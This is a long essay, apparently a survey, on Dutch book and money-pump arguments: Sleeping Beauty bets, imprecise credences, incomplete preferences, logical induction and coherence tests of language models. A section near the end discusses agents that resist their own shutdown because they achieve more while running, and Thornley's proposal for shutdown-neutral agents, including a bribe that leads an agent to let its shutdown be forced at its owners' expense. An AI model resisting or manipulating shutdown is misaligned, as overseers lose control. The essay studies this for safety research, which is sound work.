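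Before the experiment, Beauty pays $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers her, for $24, a ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed on opposite. He never offers one in a grey room. If she accepts every offer, her results are:

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought beforehand | +$22 | −$20 |
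| Tickets bought on waking | −$24 | +$18 (two tickets) |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three combinations of the day and the coins are possible, each with credence 1/3, and in two of them the second coin landed on opposite. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at ⅔ × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys in a white room, she would also buy in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. She would then gain $18 if the coin landed on opposite and lose $24 if it landed on grey, so her expected gain is ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4. She buys the ticket, which completes the book.

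Her mistake is to consider only the cases consistent with the room she sees. A ticket bought in a black room loses only if Monday's room was black and Tuesday's was grey. She is in a white room, which rules out that case, so she counts the possible gains from buying in a black room but none of the losses. Calculated before the experiment, the expected loss from buying the waking tickets is $3.

Halfers and thirders have the same credences in this case, because Beauty wakes twice however the coins land, so neither answer to the original problem is responsible for the Dutch book. Conitzer suggests that a halfer who uses evidential decision theory makes two errors, one in her credences and one in her decision theory, which cancel out when all the wakings look alike. Here her credences are right, so nothing cancels the error in her decision theory.

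Beauty could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room indicates anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty could even have had a brain scan showing that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. The book still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

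The loss doesn't depend on amnesia either. In another version, two women who think alike share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. Each treats her own choice as evidence of the other's, and together they lose $2. Conitzer is less sure that this shows irrationality, because two rational people can sometimes do worse together than they need to. But the standard examples of that involve people who want different things, unlike these two women.

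### When causal thirders are safe

In a second paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer proves a more general result in favour of causal thirders. It covers "additive" games, in which each choice adds its own amount to the total payout, whatever Beauty chooses at other times, and her choices can't affect when she wakes or what she knows later. In any such game, a causal thirder makes the choices that give the highest expected payout, as judged before the experiment.

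It follows that she is safe from Dutch books under three conditions:

- She knows in advance which bets the bookie will offer in each situation, and she doesn't forget this.
- Her bets don't affect her later wakings or the results of other bets.
- The bookie offers the same bet at any two wakings she can't tell apart.

The agent can always refuse every bet and lose nothing, so a set of bets that is sure to lose money cannot have the highest expected payout.

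Causal halfers don't have this guarantee. Suppose Beauty presses one of two buttons at each waking in the original experiment. The left button pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and the right pays $2 if it landed tails. A causal halfer presses left, because she values it at $1.50 and the right button at $1. But always pressing right earns $4 on tails, or $2 on average, while always pressing left averages $1.50.

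Outside additive games, even a causal decision theorist with the correct credences can do badly. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty three times, with no coin toss. She receives $200 if she never presses the right button, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. At each waking, she assumes that her choices at the other two are the same as each other. If she presses left at both, pressing right this time raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses right at both, pressing right this time raises it from nothing to $100. She therefore presses right all three times and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing left.

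False beliefs could even make her richer. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the researchers were playing a simpler game, which paid $100 for each press of the left button, she would still press right. But if she wrongly thought this chance was 99 per cent, she would press left and usually collect $200. Conitzer therefore warns against judging credences by how much money they lead her to win. Even the result for additive games is not decisive, he says, because a halfer may deny that Beauty, once awake, should still maximise her expected payout as calculated on Sunday.

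### What Beauty wants

In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) asks only what Beauty should do and sets aside what she should believe. (Anthropic problems are about what people should infer from their own existence or their place in the world.) In his theory, Beauty treats all the decisions linked to her present one as a single decision. She then works out its consequences using the coin's ordinary probabilities, 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

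The right bet therefore depends on how she values the combined result. If she wants as much money as possible for some cause, she adds up what she spends at both tails wakings. A ticket that pays $1 on heads and costs x dollars is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½ × 2x, so she pays up to 33 cents, like a causal thirder. *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011) treats this case alongside that of a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare.

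An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person, can reach a different price if the experiment creates people instead of waking one person twice. Suppose a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each person can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. If both buy a ticket after tails, each loses x dollars, so the average loss is also x. The expected average gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so an average utilitarian will pay up to 50 cents.

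This assumes that nobody else exists. One bystander would reduce the price to about 43 cents, because a single buyer's gain would then be averaged over two people and two buyers' losses over three. With a large population, the price approaches 33 cents. It is harder to say what a selfish person should pay, since she doesn't know which of the possible people she is. Armstrong originally treated her like the average utilitarian, which some readers found counterintuitive.

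A bookie who sells tickets to the average utilitarians for 50 cents loses 50 cents on heads and makes $1 on tails, so his expected profit is 25 cents. But his customers don't think they have made a bad bet, because they care about the average loss rather than the total.

Armstrong's approach also avoids the book with the coloured rooms. If Beauty treats her choices in the white and black rooms as one decision and uses the coins' original probabilities, she values the waking tickets at ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3. She refuses them because, unlike the evidential decision theorist, she still counts the case she has ruled out by seeing the white room.

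### A recent defence of one half

Zhang (2026) argues in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that Beauty should be a halfer and use evidential decision theory. He responds to the argument from repetition with a game that pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Over many tosses, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. He thinks counting wakings makes the same mistake. A thirder can answer that Beauty is asking about the waking she is in now, and that each waking is a separate occasion to be right or wrong.

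Zhang also rejects Elga's argument. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty learns that they haven't tossed it yet when they tell her that it is Monday. In the original experiment, they toss it on Sunday, so she doesn't learn this. Zhang concludes that her credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. This is Lewis's position, and Draper and Pust's Dutch book exploits a Beauty who holds it, even if she is an evidential decision theorist.

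Zhang gives three reasons for rejecting causal decision theory in this case, and so for dismissing Hitchcock's book. One is that the theory normally applies when the relevant facts are already settled, whereas on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice. But a causal decision theorist can reply that the theory still applies because the drug prevents Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's.

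Another reason is that a causal halfer who learned of the bookie's plan could save money by refusing to take part in the experiment. Refusing only Sunday's bet would not be enough, since she would still expect to lose $5 on the waking bets. Skyrms gives a similar answer to the agent that tries to escape Lewis's book by declining to bet on the first day. If Beauty has to avoid the experiment to protect herself from her own later choices, something is wrong with how she will make them.

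Zhang's last reason comes from a version of the case in which tails leads to a hundred wakings. A causal halfer would then accept bets that in total win $10 on heads and lose $1,000 on tails. A causal thirder would refuse these terrible bets, because her credence in heads would be 1/101. The example counts against combining causal decision theory with the halfer's credence, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up.

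Michael Titelbaum's variant raises a further difficulty for halfers. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday to decide whether to show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. When she sees red, she can rule out one of four equally likely combinations of the coin and the die. Heads is true in only one of the remaining three, so her credence in heads is then 1/3. Since it would also be 1/3 if she saw blue, Titelbaum concludes that it should already have been 1/3 when she woke, before she saw the paper.

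Zhang accepts both figures but rejects the conclusion. After tails, Beauty sees both colours, so "she sees red" and "she sees blue" don't exclude each other, and her credence before looking needn't be an average of her credences after seeing each colour. However, this means a halfer can be exploited. If she bets at her credences, she will buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents before she opens her eyes, then sell it back for 33 cents after seeing paper of either colour. She loses 17 cents at every waking, to a bookie who needs no information that she lacks.

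An evidential halfer sets lower prices but has the same problem. She pays 33 cents before looking, then sells for 20 cents if she thinks that her choice on seeing one colour indicates what she would do on seeing the other.

In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's position without using bets. He supposes that Beauty dreams during the experiment. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, which is more likely if the coin landed tails. By principles that Lewis's followers accept, her credence in heads should then fall below 1/2. To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans needs two further assumptions about what she believes in her dreams.

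## Can imprecise credences or incomplete preferences be exploited?

Halfers and thirders disagree about the right credence in heads, but both think there is one. Some evidence doesn't seem to support any particular credence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to favour a credence of 54 per cent that the next object will be toothpaste over one of 18 or 91 per cent, and more computing power wouldn't help. Isaac Levi, James Joyce and others therefore recommend an imprecise credence, a state of confidence represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. For example, the set might include a function for every probability of toothpaste from 0.1 to 0.8.

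### Missing a certain $5

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookie offers it bet A and, straight afterwards, bet B:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't change its mind about H in between.

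For an agent with a single credence p in H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every credence is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so this agent always accepts at least one bet. It needn't accept both, since at a credence of 0.9 it expects $12.50 from bet B alone and only $5 from the pair.

Each bet has a positive expected value on some of the imprecise agent's probability functions and a negative one on others. Bet A loses $5 on average if H has probability 0.8, and bet B loses $7.50 on average if H has probability 0.1. The agent therefore seems free to refuse either one. But if it refuses both, it gives up a certain $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do.

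The agent passes up $5 that the bookie was offering to give away, but it finishes with the money it started with, so the two bets are not a Dutch book. Whether an imprecise agent can also suffer a sure loss depends on how it chooses when its functions disagree.

### Choosing when the functions disagree

The most permissive rule allows any option that at least one function in the set ranks highest, so it lets the agent refuse both of Elga's bets. Levi accepted this consequence for his own theory because he did not think an agent had to judge two separate choices by the same function.

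The permissive rule has a worse consequence if the bookie offers the other side of each bet. The first bet then wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false, so it has positive expected value on the functions that give H a probability above 0.6. The second loses $15 if H is true and wins $10 if it is false, so it has positive expected value on those below 0.4. The rule permits the agent to accept both bets, which together make a Dutch book that loses $5 whether or not H is true. The agent may also refuse, so the bookie can't count on the agent taking both.

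A cautious agent could accept a bet only if every one of its functions gives the bet a positive expected value. It would pay no more than 10 cents for a $1 ticket on H, and it would want at least 80 cents to sell one. No finite set of bets that it accepts can guarantee a loss, because each function also gives the set as a whole a positive expected value. But if the agent judges bets A and B separately, the same rule makes it refuse both, so it misses the sure gain from accepting them together.

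The agent could instead bet according to the midpoint of the range, which is 0.45 for H, and would then accept both of Elga's bets. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is strange that a rational agent must be willing to pay up to $45, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if H.

Midpoints can also break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and an agent has three probability functions, each giving a different horse 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The midpoint for every horse is 0.45. If the agent prices tickets separately, it will pay $1.35 for three tickets that together pay $1. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) credits Sarah Moss with showing that an agent who follows the midpoint rule needn't bet like anyone with precise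 credences.

The same errata withdraw his objection to a worst-case rule, under which the agent picks the option whose lowest expected value across its functions is highest. The agent would refuse both bets if it judged them separately, but it knows that bet B is coming. If it accepts bet A, it will accept bet B too, because adding bet B turns a worst case of −$5 into a certain gain of $5. If it refuses bet A, it will also refuse bet B, which alone has a worst case of −$7.50. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, and it accepts bet A.

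Elga notes a drawback of this rule that Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out in 2004. The rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin whose outcome is independent of H. For 40 cents, the agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and H is true, or if it lands tails and H is false. The ticket has an even chance of winning whatever the probability of H, so its expected value is 50 cents under all the functions.

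If the agent sees the coin land heads before it buys, the ticket becomes a bet on H, worth 10 cents by the agent's lowest estimate. If it sees tails, the ticket becomes a bet against H, worth 20 cents by its lowest estimate. It would refuse the ticket either way and lose the expected gain of 10 cents, so it will pay a bookie nine cents not to tell it how the coin landed. If it had listened and bought the ticket anyway, it would have been nine cents richer in every outcome.

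### Does an earlier refusal matter?

The agent could also let its first choice affect its second. One proposal is that refusing bet A narrows its credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so it then accepts bet B. Elga replies that choosing is not evidence about H. On this proposal, if H is rain, someone unsure what to wear would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

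Alternatively, the agent could keep its credences but plan to accept bet B if it refuses bet A, and then stick to that plan. Or it could judge whole sequences of choices, which would let it refuse either bet but not both. Either rule ensures that the agent accepts at least one bet, but neither settles what it should do when it faces bet B alone.

Elga objects by imagining Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In the first, she has refused bet A and is now offered bet B. In the second, she is offered bet B without ever having been offered bet A. Her beliefs and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both, but these rules forbid her to refuse bet B in the first situation and allow her to refuse it in the second.

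Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, accepts that the two situations must be treated alike but denies that this rules out imprecise credences. He compares "Sally's credence" to a vague word such as "tall". There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If Sally refuses both bets, at least one refusal was a mistake on every acceptable credence function, so she has definitely acted irrationally. But there is no fact about which refusal it was. On functions that put her credence below 0.4, the mistake was refusing bet A, and accepting bet B now would be a second mistake. So it is not definitely true that she must accept bet B, whether or not she has already refused bet A.

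*Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* develops a similar view as a rival to representing belief by a set of functions. Roberts's reply seems to answer Elga's argument, but it is of little use to Sally because it implies that refusing both bets would be wrong without settling which one she should take. Roberts accepts that what rationality requires is sometimes indeterminate.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more directly that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga doesn't prove his claim. The planning rule looks better than Elga allows. Sally's credences leave her free to accept or refuse bet B, so her plan guarantees that she takes at least one bet without ever making her do something she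 thinks worse. Elga can still say that she has no reason to keep the plan once she has made it.

### Swapping for something slightly worse

Imprecise credences also produce incomplete preferences. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth between $10 and $80, depending on which of the agent's credence functions we use. The agent therefore prefers neither the ticket nor $45 to the other, and this remains true if we change the $45 to $44 or $46. This is called a preferential gap. If the agent were instead indifferent between $45 and the ticket, it would prefer $46 to the ticket.

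An agent's values can also leave gaps in its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't decide may still be unable to after we add a dollar to the egg. Such a person violates the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

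An agent with a gap can lose a dollar for certain in two swaps, even if it knows about both offers from the start. It starts with $45, swaps it for the ticket, and then swaps the ticket for $44. It may make each swap because it doesn't prefer what it gives up to what it gets.

This could not happen if the agent were indifferent between the ticket and $45. Since it prefers $45 to $44, it would by transitivity prefer the ticket to $44 and refuse the second swap. An agent with transitive preferences only swaps for something at least as good as what it has, so no number of swaps can leave it with something worse than it started with.

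Intransitive indifference gives no such protection. The climber who can't distinguish between mountains of similar height may swap Mont Blanc for Monte Rosa, then Monte Rosa for Gran Paradiso, and end up with a climb he likes less than Mont Blanc.

A gap in preferences can't be turned into indifference by giving the options equal utility. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell use the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If anchovy had the same utility as both, pepperoni and mushroom would have the same utility as each other.

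### Turning caution against the agent

The two-step pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent might keep the ticket, and the bookie would then just have sold a ticket for $45. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a careful agent should also refuse the first swap. Swapping can't lead to anything the agent prefers to $45, but it could lead to $44.

He then uses this caution to build a pump that the agent can't refuse. The agent has $45 and knows that it will receive up to four offers. The sequence ends as soon as it accepts one:

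| Offer | If it accepts | What it expects if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44 | $43 or the ticket |
| 2 | $43 | The ticket |
| 3 | The ticket | $45, or the ticket minus $1 |
| 4 | The ticket minus $1 | $45 |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, it has no preference between $45 and the ticket minus $1, so it might choose either. At the third, refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to the ticket but could lead to the ticket minus $1, so a cautious agent takes the ticket. At the second, it has no preference between $43 and the ticket, so again it might choose either. At the first, refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to $44 but could leave it with $43. It therefore takes the $44, although it could have kept $45 by refusing every offer.

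Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the agent pays a large sum at the start. He concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He answers the objection that nobody can rank every pair of options by pointing out that a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Similarly, he argues, an agent only needs a way to reach a ranking when it compares two options.

His argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen after it. When somebody offers the agent $44 for the ticket, the $45 it gave up is a sunk cost. Elga relied on the same idea when he said that Sally's earlier refusal couldn't affect what she should do about bet B.

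### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley rejects this assumption. He proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up $45 for the ticket would therefore refuse to trade the ticket for $44. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer $44 to the ticket.

The policy also blocks Gustafsson's longer pump. If the agent refuses $44 at the first offer, it won't take $43 at the second, and if it refuses the ticket at the third, it won't take the ticket minus $1 at the fourth. So refusing the first offer now leads to either $45 or the ticket. Neither is worse than $44, and $45 is better, so the agent will refuse the first offer out of the same caution that previously led it to accept.

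Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a formal rule. It adapts a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent rejects any option it likes less than another, and then any option it considers equal to a rejected one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans. If several acceptable plans remain, the agent avoids those that were worse than another plan at an earlier stage.

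Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never follows a plan that it likes less than another available plan, so it avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains. An agent that used a simpler rule, swapping only for things it strictly prefers, could still miss a sure gain. If it had $45, it would refuse to swap it for the ticket, even if it knew that somebody would then offer $46 for the ticket.

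The proof doesn't require fully transitive preferences, only that they contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. When chance events affect what happens during the sequence, Petersen assumes precise credences, so his results for those cases cover preference gaps that come from the agent's values but not from imprecise credences.

The rule makes an agent's choices depend on its history. Suppose two agents hold the same ticket and have the same preferences, but one paid $45 for it and the other got it as a gift. If somebody offers each $44 for the ticket, the first must refuse but the second may accept. Gustafsson would call the first agent's behaviour irrational, and he argues that agents who stick to plans in this way face further problems. But by refusing, the first agent gives up nothing it prefers to the ticket. Gustafsson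 can show that gaps make an agent lose money only if he rules out the policy that would prevent the loss.

The policy also requires foresight, and Thornley assumes that the agent knows all the coming offers and can work backwards from them. Suppose the agent pays $45 for the ticket, and the bookie unexpectedly cancels it and offers a choice between $44 and $43. Both are worse than the $45 the agent gave up, so the policy forbids both. If the agent had foreseen this, it would have kept its $45. Thornley thinks a loss caused by such ignorance isn't evidence of a fault in the agent's preferences.

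Thornley mainly argues that no theorem proves that any agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a plan when a better one was available. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove this. Savage's theorem and similar results identify which preferences a utility function can represent, but don't cover losses. Dutch book theorems concern credences, not preferences. The "complete class theorem" does concern choosing worse plans, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

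Gustafsson's money pumps are arguments with disputable assumptions rather than theorems, and his arguments for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what capable machines will do. A designer who wants a machine with incomplete preferences can give it the policy that avoids exploitation, whether or not philosophers consider that policy rational.

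### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

An agent that keeps the ticket when offered $44 looks as if it prefers the ticket to $44. This suggests the policy might gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it is limited.

He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water. Similarly, an agent that picks the ticket over $45 and $46 today might pick $46 from the same three options tomorrow.

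When options appear that the agent had never considered, the policy can dictate its choice between two options it cannot compare. If the agent takes the ticket instead of $45 and then receives a surprise offer of $44, it must keep the ticket. But Petersen proves that this effect is limited if the agent's options fall into separate groups, and it can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. However many surprises such an agent meets, it remains free to choose between the best options of each group. In the example, the policy never dictates whether the agent takes $45 or the ticket.

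A commenter on the post objects that the rule just moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen answers that the agent regarded several plans as equally choiceworthy when it picked one, and that an agent with complete preferences would not have seen the same plans that way. Both descriptions seem right. Which one matters depends on whether we care about how the agent ranks its plans beforehand or what it does afterwards, and people who want to switch the agent off care about both.

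### Gaps between shutdown times

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that such agents should still pursue their goals effectively while running.

It is hard to keep an agent with ordinary preferences from interfering with its own shutdown. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the results of being shut down to those of carrying on, or the reverse, will act on that preference. According to Thorstad, the conditions include that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it plans by working backwards, and that it doesn't care for its own sake whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent can usually achieve more while it is running,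 so it will often try to prevent shutdown.

Indifference between particular outcomes doesn't reliably prevent this, because a small improvement to one outcome ends the indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between earning $100 before a shutdown today and earning $500 over a full year. If it finds a way to earn $501 over the year, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Utility indifference deals with this by recalculating a correction for each case. Thornley instead gives the agent a preferential gap between outcomes with different shutdown times. The agent prefers $501 to $500 over the same year, but it doesn't prefer either to $100 and a shutdown today, so it has no reason to pay to delay shutdown.

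The commenter on Petersen's post fears that the agent could still interfere with the button. He imagines the agent as a committee where one member cares only about what happens if somebody presses the button and another only about what happens if nobody does. Both might gain from a deal to have the button pressed when that leads to a good outcome and left alone otherwise. Petersen replies that Thornley adds further requirements to prevent this. But Petersen had not yet worked out exactly how an agent would behave if it met all of them and followed his rule.

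Suppose the agent with gaps considers each shutdown time separately, and prefers one option to another if it is better for some shutdown times and worse for none. The utility-indifferent agent had to accept a bet that gained it one cent if nobody pressed the button and cost it $1 million if somebody did. The agent with gaps doesn't have to, because the bet leaves it much worse off if somebody presses the button. But the bet also leaves it better off if nobody does, so it has a gap between accepting and refusing, and may still accept. Petersen's rule also allows it to accept, since the agent prefers neither plan to the other.

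A bribe is more dangerous. Suppose the agent will earn $100 if it is shut down today and $1 million if it runs for the year, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a shutdown today. A rival offers it one cent, paid whatever happens, to let him raise that chance to 99 per cent. The agent accepts, because it will be a cent richer whenever it is shut down and it has no preference between the two shutdown times. Its expected earnings fall by about $980,000. The agent has lost nothing by its own preferences, but its owners have lost a lot, and it has helped to force its own shutdown. This is an example of Thorstad's complaint that such agents ignore their influence on how long they run. The gap in the agent's preferences gives it no reason to refuse the cent, so its designers would have to rely on Thornley's further requirements to make it refuse.

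## Can reasoners with limited computing power avoid exploitation?

Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps requires an agent to foresee the offers it will receive and reason backwards from them. Having coherent credences requires far more reasoning, because the axioms of probability apply to mathematical claims as well as to claims about the world.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. Its input might depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or we might know exactly what it is doing, such as checking whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the answer, which we can do just by thinking.

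The axioms rule out the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, a coherent agent is at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a coherent agent must be as confident that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

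A bookie can profit from anyone who is not logically omniscient. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and a bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, he pays the agent 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the agent loses 90 cents. If it isn't, he sells the agent the same ticket for 10 cents, and the agent loses 10 cents. Unlike tomorrow's weather, the digit could not have been different, so the agent faces a sure loss. The bookie's only advantage is that he has done more arithmetic, since he has no inside information about the world.

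The agent could in principle have found the fault by reasoning alone, so the case meets Hájek's condition for a Dutch book to reveal a defect. But the calculation might cost more than the 10 cents at stake.

The problem arises even without advanced mathematics. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites a known result that checking whether credences in logically related sentences are coherent is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and the time existing methods take can grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

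### Hacking's weaker requirement

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, which holds agents only to the logical relations they know about. For example, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A once it knows that A implies B. The agent with credence 0.1 in a 7 is therefore blameless until it learns what the digit is, because the bookie who has calculated the digit is betting with information the agent lacks.

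Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't settle what credences an agent should have before it finds a proof. An agent could be almost certain, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9 without breaking any rule, but we would still distrust its reasoning. Their own approach keeps the bookie and limits his computing power.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

In logical induction, a reasoner posts prices every day, forever, for shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. A slow process proves one theorem after another, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.

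A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the posted prices. It must run in polynomial time, so the time it takes on day n can't exceed some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way the sentences could be true or false that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Without the limit on losses, a trader could count as exploiting the reasoner just by buying a share every day in a sentence that nobody can settle, even though its possible losses would grow forever along with its possible gains.

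Suppose that on day n the reasoner posts a price for the claim that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. Nobody knows a way to find that digit in polynomial time, but if such digits behave like random ones, about a tenth of them are 7s. If the reasoner keeps the price at 30 cents, a trader can sell some shares, wait for a proof of the digit, and then do the same with a later digit. The trader gains 30 cents per share if the digit isn't a 7 and loses 70 cents if it is. If the trader risks a tenth of its wealth each time, it can never lose more than it started with, and its wealth grows by about 2.8 per cent per sale in the long run. The trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor can't keep its price at 30 cents. Its price approaches 10 cents, even though it hasn't computed the digits.

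Traders can also profit when prices violate logical relations between sentences. If two sentences exclude each other and their prices add up to $1.20, a trader that sells one share of each gains at least 20 cents. A logical inductor can make this mistake occasionally, but it can't keep making it in a pattern that a fast trader could recognise. In the limit, its prices are coherent.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

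Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can find such prices. Suppose there is one share and one trader, whose program the reasoner can read. The trader buys when the price is below 60 cents and sells when it is above, placing smaller orders as the price nears 60. The reasoner sets the price at 60 cents, and the trader does nothing. If the trader would buy at any price, the reasoner charges $1, the most the share could be worth, and if it would sell at any price, the reasoner sets the price at zero. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the price, there is always a price at which it can't profit.

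With many shares, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable set of prices exists. The program only approximates these prices, so the trader can still gain a little. The program limits this gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds $1.

There are infinitely many possible traders, so the program combines them into a single "trading firm". It works through a list of all the traders, scales back any orders that could lose more than a fixed budget, and gives each trader a smaller slice of the firm than the one before, which keeps the firm's total risk finite. If one trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, so could its slice of the firm. The other slices could lose only a limited amount in total, so the firm's profits would be unlimited too. But the prices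 cap the firm's profits at $1, so there is no such trader.

### What logical induction does not promise

A trader can still win a limited amount from a logical inductor, and the limit may be very high. In this construction, each trader's slice of the firm is half as big as the one before, so the limit on its winnings doubles with each place in the list. For the hundredth trader, the limit is more than 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. Similarly, the agent that learned about a coin had a limit on its losses that depended on how much weight its prior gave to the truth.

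The criterion also applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices, so changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner meets it. A logical inductor could post absurd prices for its first thousand days and still meet the criterion.

The criterion also doesn't protect a reasoner from traders who spend longer computing their trades. A bookie with enough time to compute the 10ⁿth digit before he bets on it can buy the share for 10 cents when the digit is a 7 and sell it for 10 cents when it isn't. He makes 18 cents a day on average and never loses, however long the reasoner has been learning.

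Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions are worth working on. Most of its good properties appear only in the long run, and the guarantees about how long that takes are poor.

A simpler restriction limits how many bets the bookie can combine. Suppose an agent will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on each of three horses in the same race. Two tickets don't make a Dutch book, because they cost $1 together and one may win. But selling all three guarantees the bookie at least 50 cents, because they cost $1.50 and pay at most $1. Dragonevskiy grades reasoners by the largest number of related propositions a bookie can combine and still be unable to guarantee himself more than some small profit. For any fixed number, a computer can check in polynomial time whether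 a reasoner passes, which makes this a practical test for language models.

### Do language models' answers admit Dutch books?

A language model will state a probability for almost anything, and researchers can treat its answers as betting prices. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about future events. The basic questions came from a public forecasting benchmark, and the researchers wrote the negations and other variations themselves. They ran three tests, with ten scenarios each:

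- The model gives probabilities for two descriptions of the same event, which should be equal.
- It gives probabilities for six events, each of which includes the one before or after it, such as a share price falling below a series of thresholds. A more inclusive event should never be less probable.
- It gives probabilities for an event and its negation, which should sum to 1.

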